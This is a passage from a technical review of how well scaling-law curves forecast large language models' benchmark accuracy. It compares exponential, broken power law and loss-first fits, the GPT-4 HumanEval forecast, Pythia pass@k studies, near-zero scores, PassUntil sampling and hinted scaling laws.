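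In the worked example, a one-point error in the smaller model's score moves the forecast at C = 1,000 by four points. If the model really scores 5% but the test returns 4%, b comes out at 0.30 instead of 0.27, and the forecast rises from 63% to 67%. If the test returns 6%, b is 0.24 and the forecast falls to 59%. A one-point error in the larger model's score has a slightly smaller effect, with 19% or 21% in place of 20% giving a forecast of 60% or 65%. If both scores are off by a point in opposite directions, the forecast can be as low as 56% or as high as 69%.

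At C = 1,000, the height of the line is three times the second plotted value minus twice the first, so an error in the first value is doubled and an error in the second is tripled. Two-point forecasts are usable only because converting back to accuracy shrinks the error. A shift of 0.1 on the plot changes accuracy by about 3 points at 63%, and never by more than about 4.

Fitting more models reduces the error of an extrapolation, but the error still grows with distance from the data. If five models are spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, each with an error of 0.06 on the plotted scale, the regression line has a typical error of 0.08 at ten times the largest model's compute and 0.12 at a hundred times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening for loss, with a 90% band that assumes the irreducible loss is known. Having to estimate that loss, or the ceiling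 term c in the exponential form, adds more uncertainty.

### Fitting accuracy directly

The alternative to fitting a straight line is to search for the a and b that minimise the squared errors in accuracy itself. This changes how much each model influences the fit. Predicting 2% for a model that scored 1% is a large error on the straight-line plot, but on the accuracy scale it is an error of one percentage point, the same as predicting 51% for a model that scored 50%.

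Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 2%, 20% and 42%. No curve of the simple form passes through all three scores. The straight-line fit gives 2.4%, 17% and 44%, which is close for the smallest model but three points too low for the middle one. Fitting accuracy directly by least squares gives 3.7%, 19% and 43%. For the next two tenfold increases in compute, the straight-line fit predicts 68% and 83%, and the direct fit predicts 65% and 80%. The three-point gap is entirely due to how much weight each method gives the 2% score.

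Whether to fit on the original or the logarithmic scale depends on the errors. A 2016 physics paper, *Response to rebuttal to Comment on Letter "Excitons in Molecular Aggregates"*, argues that an ordinary power law should be fitted on the original scale if the errors are about the same size at every point, and on the logarithmic scale if they are proportional to the value. Benchmark scores fit neither description neatly, because chance errors are largest in the middle of the scale and training noise can be any size.

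A weighted straight line is a reasonable compromise, since it gives less weight to the points that the double logarithm has stretched most. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something close to this for a different curve, L = KD^(−α) + L∞, which relates loss to the amount of data D. It tries 400 values of L∞, fits a weighted line for each, and keeps the value with the smallest error. The weights come from the spread across three repeated runs. A direct fit on the original scale gave exponents within 0.006 of those from the weighted lines. The same method can be used for the exponential form with a ceiling term, because −log y = aC^(−b) + c has the same shape.

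Once the formula includes c, or accuracy is fitted directly, there is no exact solution and the constants must be found by numerical search. To fit the version with a ceiling, Krajewski and colleagues start an optimiser from a grid of initial values and keep the best result. They also replace squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the influence of outliers. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which studies loss laws, explains that such details matter because, when several sets of constants fit equally well, the optimiser determines which one the researcher gets.

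Scaling-law papers fit their curves in many different ways. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists linear least squares on logarithmic axes, nonlinear least squares, Huber losses and several optimisers, and some of the papers it covers do not specify how they initialised the search.

### Uncertainty intervals

Most forecasts of benchmark scores come as a single number. Xu and colleagues report each forecast's error but no interval around the forecast. Krajewski and colleagues do the same, though they acknowledge the omission and suggest bootstrap intervals as future work. Hu and colleagues used a bootstrap on one set of tasks with just 20 questions each, but only to put error bars on the measured scores.

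The bootstrap is an easy way to get an interval for the forecast. The developer draws a new set of questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, recomputes every model's score on it, refits the curve and records the forecast. After a thousand rounds, the middle 90% of the forecasts form the interval. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of this for its exponents instead of the delta method, a standard shortcut formula, because the delta method understates uncertainty when there are few data points. That paper had 18 points per fit, while a model ladder often has fewer than ten.

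Resampling questions measures only the error that comes from the choice of questions. It leaves out variation between training runs, which requires repeated training to measure, and it assumes the shape of the curve is right. In the worked example, with 500 questions per model, chance errors in the two scores give a 90% interval of roughly 52% to 72% around the forecast of 63%. The logistic curve through the same two scores forecasts 85%, which is outside that interval.

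## How close have the forecasts come, and do rival methods do better?

Testing a curve on larger, held-out models can show that it has the wrong shape, which an interval computed from the small models' scores cannot. In the two main tests on whole benchmarks, the exponential curve's average error was about 2 percentage points when the larger models had up to 6.7 times the compute of the fitted ones, and about 3 points when the target had 27 times. It beat the other curves based on compute in both tests, and it also beat loss-first forecasts. But its error on some benchmarks was as high as 6 points, and the evidence comes from few models.

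### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known forecast, which predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval. The company registered its predictions before training finished and used only information from before the run, so it could not adjust the method to fit the result. The smaller models used for the forecast each had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest of the 164 problems out of its forecast and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It then fitted −mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k) and extended the line to GPT-4. If C is a fraction of GPT-4's compute, as in the company's plots, C = 1 for GPT-4, so α is the forecast of −mean(log pass rate).

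The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, was very accurate. The company reports that the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This may be because the formula has no ceiling term. It predicts pass rates very close to 100% on problems that small models already solve often, so a model that still makes occasional mistakes will score below the prediction.

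OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or more, far beyond any later test of this formula on whole benchmarks discussed here. But it had also chosen problems that suited the formula, since even the smaller models could sometimes solve them. The company gave no errors in percentage points, and there is no predicted score to compare with the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on the full benchmark. OpenAI also described a task that no such curve would have predicted, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

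### Four methods and one large model

Xu and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on whole benchmarks. They forecast their 70-billion-parameter model's scores from the eight smaller models in four ways:

- The exponential fit goes straight from compute to accuracy.
- The pass-rate fit does the same for the pass rate over sampled answers. Its error is the gap to the target's pass rate instead of its ordinary accuracy, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.
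- BNSL is the broken power law.
- The loss-first forecast goes through the target's training or validation loss.

The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Target's actual score | Exponential | Pass-rate fit | BNSL | Loss-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.55% | 4.00 | 6.71 | 4.23 | 9.39 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.02% | 3.86 | 8.80 | 5.88 | 6.95 |
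| BBH (reasoning) | 81.69% | 0.64 | 3.51 | 13.05 | 2.33 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 80.66% | 0.68 | 4.00 | 5.86 | 5.81 |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.00% | 1.75 | 7.34 | 2.55 | 5.52 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 58.20% | 6.00 | 6.78 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| DROP (reading) | 76.82% | 4.11 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 5.37 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 57.28% | 3.72 | 2.74 | 7.42 | 5.55 |
| Mean error | | 3.10 | 5.02 | 5.17 | 5.29 |
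| Largest error | | 6.00 | 8.80 | 13.05 | 9.39 |

The exponential fit had the smallest error on five of the eight benchmarks and the lowest mean error. Xu and colleagues call a forecast accurate if its error is under 2 points and invalid if its error is over 5 points. By that standard, the exponential was accurate on three benchmarks and invalid only on AGIEval, while the loss-first forecast was invalid on six.

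Chance explains little of this, except on MBPP. BBH has 6,511 questions, so the typical chance error in a score of 82% is half a point. MBPP has only 500, so the target's score is uncertain by about 2 points, and the exponential's error of 1.75 points is within that uncertainty.

The paper also reports scores for Qwen2-72B, an open model of nearly the same size as the target from another company, which help in judging whether an average error of 3 points is good. Guessing that the target would match Qwen2-72B on every benchmark would have given a mean error of 2.62 points and a largest error of 5.96, slightly better than any of the four methods. The comparison is harsh, since a developer training the largest model yet has no similar model to look up. But for a developer who is catching up with others, looking up a rival's scores may work about as well as fitting a single curve.

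All eight errors also come from one target model. If that training run went unusually well, the model's scores would tend to be high on every benchmark, and a method that usually guesses too high would look accurate. The table is therefore weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be. Xu and colleagues also used the four methods as baselines for their own method, COD, which fits a curve to each group of similar questions and did better than all of them. People usually take more care over their own method than over baselines, so the baselines might do somewhat better if someone else ran them.

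### Does a more flexible curve do better?

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed BNSL, short for broken neural scaling law, in 2022 for trends that change direction. The version with one bend, which Krajewski and colleagues tested, is

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Q is accuracy, and a and b set the curve's starting level and scale. The constant d is the compute at which the curve bends, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1, so Q − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. Well above d, the bracket behaves like (C/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). If c₀ = −0.5 and c₁ = 0.4, Q − a grows as C^0.5 before the bend, roughly tripling with each tenfold increase in compute. After the bend it grows as C^0.1, or by about a quarter per tenfold increase. With c₀ still at −0.5, a c₁ above 0.5 makes accuracy fall after the bend, which the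 exponential form cannot represent.

The drawback of this freedom is that the small models' scores may contain no information about the bend. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 10%, 20% and 40%. A power law that doubles the score at each step fits all three exactly. BNSL can reproduce that power law and then bend anywhere beyond the third model, and it will fit the data equally well. With no bend, it forecasts 80% for the next model and an impossible 160% for the one after. With a sharp bend just past the third model, it can forecast 40% for both. The exponential form, fitted by the straight-line method, misses the three known scores by one or two points, but it gives a single forecast for each model, 55% for the next and 69% for the one after.

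Xu and colleagues ran into roughly this problem. They argue that large models' scores often change direction because an ability emerges or a benchmark saturates, and that a formula fitted to small models cannot predict the change. BNSL's error of 13.05 points on BBH is the largest in their comparison and accounts for most of the gap between its mean error and the exponential's. Without BBH, BNSL's mean error would be 4.0 points and the exponential's 3.4.

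They also tried adding Qwen2-72B's scores to the fits, as if it were another model in the series. BNSL's error on BBH fell to 1.28 points, and its mean error fell from 5.17 to 3.60. The exponential's mean error barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.08. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither formula gained from the extra point, but by their own measurements BNSL did. A single score at the far end was enough to determine where BNSL's curve went. Adding Qwen2-72B also pulled both curves towards the other company's model, which scored 5 points above the target on MATH and 6 points above it on AGIEval. With it in the fit, both formulas missed both benchmarks by about 6 points.

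Krajewski and colleagues gave BNSL a fairer chance, with far more models and a shorter extrapolation. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens of training text. The text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics, so that the models would learn something about each kind of benchmark. For the comparison they used models with 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted both formulas to the runs between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of the larger ones. These are the average errors in percentage points:

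| Benchmark | Exponential | BNSL |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| Winogrande | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Average | 2.03 | 2.54 |

The exponential and BNSL each had the smaller error on six benchmarks. The exponential had the lower average error because BNSL's largest errors were larger, particularly on ARC-Easy, Winogrande and GSM8K. In relative terms the averages were close, at 4.7% and 5.0%. Krajewski and colleagues reasonably conclude that both formulas extrapolate well and that their exponential is slightly better. When they moved the cutoff between fitted and held-out models, the exponential's error generally stayed more stable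 than BNSL's.

The gap between the formulas was much smaller here than in Xu and colleagues' test, probably for two reasons. Krajewski and colleagues had dozens of runs to fit BNSL's six constants, while Xu and colleagues had eight models. The forecasts were also easier, because the error was averaged over held-out runs that included one barely past the cutoff, at 7×10^21 FLOP, while the largest was 6.7 times beyond it.

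A shorter extrapolation did not guarantee a smaller error on a given benchmark. In this test, the exponential's predictions were off by 5.6 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on TriviaQA. In Xu and colleagues' test, which extrapolated to 27 times the compute, they were off by 4.0 and 0.7. Some of the difference may be luck, because one of the two tests had only a single target.

### Forecasting the loss first

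A loss-first forecast predicts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. The first step is easier and has an excellent record. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on an internal collection of code. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without using partial results from the run, and reports that it was highly accurate.

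The hard step is converting the loss into a score. For its Llama 3 models, Meta's team first related training compute to a normalised loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues did much the same with their model ladder. Krajewski and colleagues credit them with strong fits on tests in which the model ranks the options by probability, but note that when the model must write code or a free-form answer, it isn't obvious which loss to use or how to convert it into a score.

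*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that several groups have found that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is larger and the other saw more text. A developer could therefore fit one curve from loss to accuracy for models that split their compute differently between size and training text. A fit from compute alone has to assume that they all split it the same way.

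The main worry is that errors in forecasting loss add to errors in converting loss to accuracy. Suppose a model's true loss will be 1.90 and the forecast is off by one percent, or 0.019. If scores on some benchmark rise by 20 points as the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the accuracy forecast will be off by about 4 points, even if the conversion curve is perfect.

Loss-first forecasts did worse than the alternatives in both head-to-head tests. In Xu and colleagues' test, the loss-first method had a mean error of 5.29 points, the highest of the four methods. Krajewski and colleagues compared direct fits with two loss-first versions, one using a straight line to convert loss to accuracy and the other an S-shaped curve. R² is for the models used in the fit, and the error is for the larger held-out models.

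| Method | R² on the fitted models | Average error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.986 | 1.5 points |
| BNSL | 0.993 | 2.0 points |
| Loss-first, straight line | 0.943 | 4.4 points |
| Loss-first, S-shaped curve | 0.974 | 4.7 points |

The exponential and BNSL have average errors of 1.5 and 2.0 here, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 in the twelve-benchmark table. The paper describes both sets as averages over all benchmarks, but 1.5 and 2.0 are exactly the averages of the first five rows of the longer table, and the relative errors match as well. Those rows are ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, all multiple-choice tests. The comparison with loss-first forecasts therefore seems to leave out the mathematics and coding benchmarks. This makes the result stronger evidence against loss-first forecasts in one way, since they should do best on multiple choice, but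 it also means the table gives no evidence about written answers.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the worse extrapolation of loss-first forecasts to compounding errors. They write that these forecasts often fitted the small models better than direct fits did, but in their reported averages both loss-first versions fitted the small models less closely. A poorly chosen curve for converting loss to accuracy might explain the worse extrapolation equally well, and a better curve might narrow the gap. But the gap is large, and the loss-first forecasts were also more sensitive to the cutoff between fitted and held-out models.

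Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models with the same loss can get different scores. On the C-Eval exam questions, their smaller models could outscore larger ones at the same training loss. They suggest that a small model needs more training steps to reach a given loss and may generalise better as a result. On GSM8K, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate always scored worse than models with the same loss trained at a constant learning rate.

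If small models do score higher than large ones at the same loss, a conversion curve fitted to small models should overestimate a large model's score. Yet Xu and colleagues report that the loss-first forecast predicted too low a ceiling on MATH and MMLU-Pro, so some other error must have affected it. Their baseline used the loss on training or validation text. The Llama 3 team and Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the benchmark's own answers, which is closer to what the score measures, so the result is weaker evidence against their forecasts.

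### How often does loss track performance?

Lourie and colleagues checked how often performance tracks loss cleanly, using results for 46 tasks published by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They plotted performance against a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On 18 tasks (39%), the points lay close to a straight line. On the other 28, performance rose and then fell, got worse as the loss decreased, showed no trend, scattered widely or jumped suddenly.

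The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a close straight-line fit. Patel and colleagues wrongly describe it as a measure of how well forecasts extrapolated. The 28 exceptions include tasks that follow an S-shaped curve, which the researchers set apart because such curves are hard to extrapolate. The exponential form predicts an S-shape, and many loss-first methods use one, so 39% underestimates how often there is any regular trend. Tasks on which larger models did worse, or on which scale changed nothing, are a more serious problem, because neither a direct fit nor a loss-first forecast can handle them with its usual formula.

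The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation, the two sets of models fall on the same curve if the loss is measured on C4 text. If it is measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appear much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, switching from C4 text to code reversed which collection looked better. A developer who uses one data mixture for the whole ladder avoids this problem, but the conversion curve still depends on the text chosen.

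Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlight clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in the other group's, and the two versions of the test had different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregular trends therefore come from flaws in the experiment that a more careful one would remove. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques for measuring and fitting scaling laws may overcome these problems.

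One such attempt keeps the two-step approach but replaces the loss with more informative measures. Patel and colleagues pass a worked solution, written by a person or a stronger model, through the model under test. At each token they record measures such as how many other tokens the model ranked above the right one, or whether the right one was in its top five. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right tokens highly at the crucial steps, so the proxies can improve before the benchmark score does.

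Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints of a training run to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. Their error was about half that of forecasts based on loss or compute. The model stayed the same size and only trained for longer, so this is a different task from predicting a larger model's accuracy.

The choice of proxies also matters. When the researchers ranked reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, no single proxy was best on all of them. Even when they used all the results to choose, the best single proxy had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the scores, while a combination of three reached 0.88. With the target benchmarks held out, as they would be in practice, the best combinations reached 0.81. That is strong for ranking models, but a ranking doesn't give a developer an expected score.

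### How far ahead can a forecast reach?

Most of these tests use a single gap between the fitted models and the target. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* varied the gap to measure how much forecasts worsen when the fitted models are very small. It used eight training checkpoints from each of the eight Pythia models, an open family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each checkpoint made many attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems.

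They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and fitted

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

which is the exponential form with a ceiling term and no guess floor. They estimated the three constants separately for each k. Their target was the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, or about 2.2×10^22 FLOP. They fitted the curve using only models below some limit on compute, forecast the target, raised the limit and repeated the process.

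On GSM8K, the forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 became reliable once the fit included a model with at least about 1/100 of the target model's training compute. For k = 10,000, the fit needed a model with at least about 1/30. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

"Reliable" here means an error of about 10% in −log(pass@k) for k = 1 and k = 100. With that error, the forecast would be about 4% or 7% for a model whose true pass rate is 5%, and 47% or 54% for one whose true pass rate is 50%. Both would satisfy a developer who needs accuracy only to within a few percentage points, but the forecast for the weaker model could be off by a third of its true pass rate.

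The fitted constants may be misleading. At k = 1, the fit to all the checkpoints put E₀ at about 2 on GSM8K, which would mean that no amount of compute could get a Pythia model past exp(−2), or about 14%, in a single attempt. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model, which had mathematics in its training data, scored around 60%. The 14% limit presumably comes from the Pythia training recipe, or from the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from models that score far below it, and has little to do with GSM8K. E₀ falls as k increases and is about zero by k = 100.

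The same study tested a relative of the loss-first forecast. In place of compute, it used G, the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's worked solutions:

−log(pass@k) = ξ₀ + K₀·(−log G)^κ

On GSM8K, this formula's constants settled much sooner and were already close to their final values when the largest fitted checkpoint had a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, its forecasts were no better overall than the compute formula's. They were slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. On MATH, the stability advantage disappeared, and the compute exponent was steady over a wider range than κ was. The formula also requires the target's value of G, which nobody can measure before training. A developer would have to forecast G from compute, which adds a second source of error.

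Krajewski and colleagues extended their own formula to repeated attempts in a simpler way, with one equation for every k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

The last term lets extra attempts help more as models get larger, which they saw on HumanEval. They fitted the four constants to runs below 6×10^21 FLOP with at most 32 attempts. On the held-out results, the average error was 2.8 points, higher than the 1.7 for single attempts. This forecast had to extrapolate in the number of attempts as well as in compute.

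Forecasts in the Pythia study reached about two orders of magnitude, while OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 reached at least three. The Pythia study drew its problems at random and fitted one curve to all of them, whereas OpenAI removed the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The Pythia researchers think such sorting may make longer forecasts possible, and they leave the question of which kind of sorting works best to later experiments.

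## What happens when the small models score near zero?

When every small model scores zero, the exponential form fits the scores perfectly but can predict almost any accuracy for larger models. Estimating the constants a and b requires differences between the small models' scores, and here there are none. The zeros only limit how high the curve can be at the small models' scale.

Suppose three models with C = 1, 10 and 100 each get none of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right. These three curves of the form exp(−aC^(−b)) all agree with that result:

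| a | b | Score at C = 100 | Score at C = 1,000 | Score at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.03% | 2% | 13% |
| 127 | 0.6 | 0.03% | 13% | 60% |

On each curve, the three models together are expected to give at most 0.5 correct answers, so three zeros are the most likely outcome. But the curves' forecasts for a model with 100 times the largest model's compute range from under 1% to 60%. Minimising squared errors does not single out one of these curves, and the result depends on where the search starts. The straight-line method cannot plot a score of zero.

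### A few correct answers

Scores just above zero help less than one might expect. Suppose a model with C = 1 scores 0.5% on the same benchmark (about 7 correct answers) and a model with C = 10 scores 1% (about 13). The curve through these scores has b = 0.06 and forecasts 4.9% at C = 10,000.

The standard error of the first score is 0.2 points, or fewer than three questions. Moving that score by one standard error, and leaving the second alone, changes the forecast a great deal:

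| Score at C = 1 | b | Forecast at C = 1,000 | Forecast at C = 10,000 | Compute needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.10 | 5.5% | 10% | about 10^9 |
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 3.1% | 4.9% | about 10^15 |
| 0.7% | 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.5% | about 10^26 |

The forecast at C = 10,000 varies fourfold, and the second score also has an error of 0.3 points. If both models' true score is 0.7%, the exponential curve is flat and forecasts 0.7% at every scale. A logistic curve is even less stable. Lowering the first score from 0.7% to 0.3% raises the logistic forecast at C = 10,000 from 3% to 28%.

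All three values of b are also far below the exponent of about 0.37 that the fits of Krajewski and colleagues seem to imply for GSM8K. If the true exponent were 0.37 and the larger model's true score were 1%, the smaller model's true score would be 0.002%, and nearly all its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Those guesses would make the fitted exponent too small, and the fit would forecast 5% at C = 10,000, where the true curve gives 70%. Lucky guesses by the smallest models therefore tend to make the forecast too low.

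When models can score points by guessing, a wider range of low pass rates is hard to distinguish from zero. On a four-option test with 1,319 questions, a model that only guesses has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A model that knows 1% of the answers has an expected score of 25.75%, a difference smaller than that error. Converting scores to pass rates by correcting for guessing raises the standard error to 1.6 points, about six times the error at a 1% pass rate on a test where guessing earns nothing. About half of the models that only guess will score below 25%, which converts to a negative pass rate, whose logarithm is undefined.

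### Leaving out the lowest scores

The simplest remedy is to fit the curve only to models that score clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues require a margin of five points. The remaining models are larger, so the developer has to either pay for a more expensive set of models or fit the curve to fewer data points.

Krajewski and colleagues also estimated how large the fitted models must be. They raised the cutoff between fitted and held-out models from 6×10^19 FLOP, and at each cutoff they counted a fit as a success if its average relative error on the larger models was below 10%. They then estimated the threshold above which a fit was more likely than not to succeed. This threshold varied by benchmark, and fits with lower cutoffs were brittle. The exponential form had the lowest thresholds, slightly below BNSL's.

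The 10% criterion allows fewer points of error on hard benchmarks, where scores are lower. With the cutoff at 6×10^21 FLOP, the exponential form failed it on LBPP with an error of 1.5 points but passed on GSM8K with an error of 5.6 points. A threshold for "reliable" forecasts therefore depends on whether a developer needs to limit relative or absolute error.

The threshold also depends on the training text. When the same researchers trained models on web pages alone, scores on the mathematics and coding benchmarks stayed at chance, even with 6×10^21 FLOP. A developer can measure a threshold only after training models well above it, so thresholds from one ladder are at best a rough guide for the next. Krajewski and colleagues recommend that future studies state the threshold they used and how often fits succeed at that threshold.

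Xu and colleagues leave out questions instead of models, dropping any question that no small model solves in 100 sampled answers. Their first reason is that the large model may easily solve a question that every small model fails, and the zeros give no information about when that will happen. Their second is that grouping such questions with ones that small models occasionally solve would lower the group's average and spoil its fit.

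Luck partly determines which questions count as unsolvable. If the best small model solves a question 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Averaging in the two neighbouring checkpoints gives 300 tries and cuts that chance to 5%. Xu and colleagues then estimate the target model's score on the unsolved questions from its forecast score on the others, which assumes that the relationship between the two scores stays stable as models grow.

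That assumption is weakest when the fitted models are very small. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method predicts the accuracy of a model with about 10 billion parameters poorly when it is fitted to models with at most 2 billion, because the small models fail or barely solve too many of the questions. They suggest that fitting each question separately, as Hu and colleagues did in 2023, tends to be more robust in this case.

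### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that fails a question on its first attempt may still have a small chance of solving it, which researchers can estimate by letting it try many times. In PassUntil, an evaluation method from Hu and colleagues, the model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K tries, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 tries, or 10,000 on HumanEval, so the method can detect pass rates as low as about 0.001%.

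Varying the number of tries by question is better than using a fixed number because questions with lower pass rates get more tries. A question with a pass rate of 50% takes about two tries per success, and one with a pass rate of 0.01% takes about 10,000.

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the most likely value given the data, but on average it is too high. With r = 1, a model that solves a question 0.1% of the time will occasionally succeed on its first or second try and get an estimate of 100% or 50%. These rare cases raise the average estimate to about 0.7%, seven times the true rate. With r = 2, the average is still about twice the true rate. The standard correction is (r−1)/(K−1), which requires r to be at least 2. This bias may not have affected HumanEval. The pass rates that Hu and colleagues list for two of its problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, so they seem to have counted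 successes in 1,600 tries, which gives an unbiased estimate.

To test whether tiny pass rates are predictable, they trained two series of models, one on code and one on code and other text. Each series ran from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the exponential form to the six smaller models in a series and forecast the largest. They did this in two ways:

- The benchmark-level fit averages the pass rates over all questions and fits one curve to the averages.
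- The question-level fit gives each question its own curve and averages the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Training text | Measured pass rate | Benchmark-level forecast | Question-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | code and other text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | code and other text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | code and other text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

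The paper's abstract highlights a deviation of "merely 0.05%", which is the relative error in the first row. The pass rate there was 6%, so the forecast was off by 0.003 percentage points. With 1,600 tries per problem, chance alone would shift the measured pass rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the near-perfect match was partly luck. The question-level forecasts in the other rows were off by 3%, 2% and 19%.

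The plain benchmark-level fit, the method most developers would try first, was off by 9% in the first row and 21% in the second. It beat the question-level fit on Emoji Movie, with an error of 9% against 19%. In absolute terms, every error in the table is under one percentage point, but this is a weak test because the pass rates are so low.

The question-level forecasts also rely partly on loss. Some questions were so hard that the small models had too few non-zero pass rates to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues forecast the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using a relationship estimated on easier questions. The largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit, so none of these results is evidence that tiny pass rates can support a long extrapolation.

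Sampling this heavily also takes a lot of compute. At 100,000 tries per question, one model could need up to 132 million answers for GSM8K. Xu and colleagues call the overhead of such an evaluation prohibitive, but their own figures suggest that this depends on the size of the model. They estimate that 100 evaluations take about 0.002% as much compute as training their 12-billion-parameter model, which implies at most 2% for 100,000. By the same arithmetic, that many evaluations would take more compute than training their smallest model, which saw far less text, and small models need the most tries.

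The method requires guessing to score zero, because lucky guesses would otherwise obscure the pass rates it measures. Models can sometimes guess correctly even when they have to write out the answer. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which a model could produce by accident. Small and large models had similar pass rates on those questions.

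On three of eight tasks that tested whether a model could pick up an unusual pattern from examples, at least one of the two smallest models still had no success after 100,000 tries. On the other five, the pass rates were measurable but rose faster than the exponential form allows, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence.

### Giving small models part of the answer

Another approach keeps the number of tries modest and makes the questions easier. In November 2026, Suze van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford published a method of this kind in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They give the model a controlled amount of help, measure how accuracy rises with help and with compute, and then forecast the score of a larger model with no help. They tested three kinds of hint:

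- **Truncation:** The model sees the first part of a worked solution, and the hint level H is the share of the solution shown.
- **Masking:** The model sees the whole solution with some words hidden, and H is the share of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing:** A stronger model, the teacher, helps choose each token. Both models give every possible next token a numerical score, called a logit, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's.

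The researchers remove the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking, so the model can't copy it. In all three methods, H = 0 is the original benchmark.

They then fit one formula to all the models at all the hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A−L)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A and L are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, and F is a floor for models whose accuracy has not yet begun to rise. The three β constants determine how strongly accuracy responds to compute and to hints, and where the rise begins.

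A made-up example shows how this produces a forecast. Take A = 1, L = F = 0, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −9. Two small models would then score as follows:

| Hint level | C = 1 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |

The first row is useless, but in the others, showing a model another quarter of the solution raises its score as much as ten times the training compute does. The model with C = 10 scores 27% when it sees three quarters of the solution. Without the hint, a model should need three tenfold increases in compute to reach the same score, which is C = 10,000.

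The forecast depends on the assumption that hints and compute trade off at a fixed rate, down to a hint level of zero. The Stanford researchers found roughly that pattern in most of their data, with larger departures near the floor. Andy Jones found something similar in 2021 when he varied the size of a board game instead of a hint. As the board grew, the curve relating compute to performance moved sideways and kept its shape.

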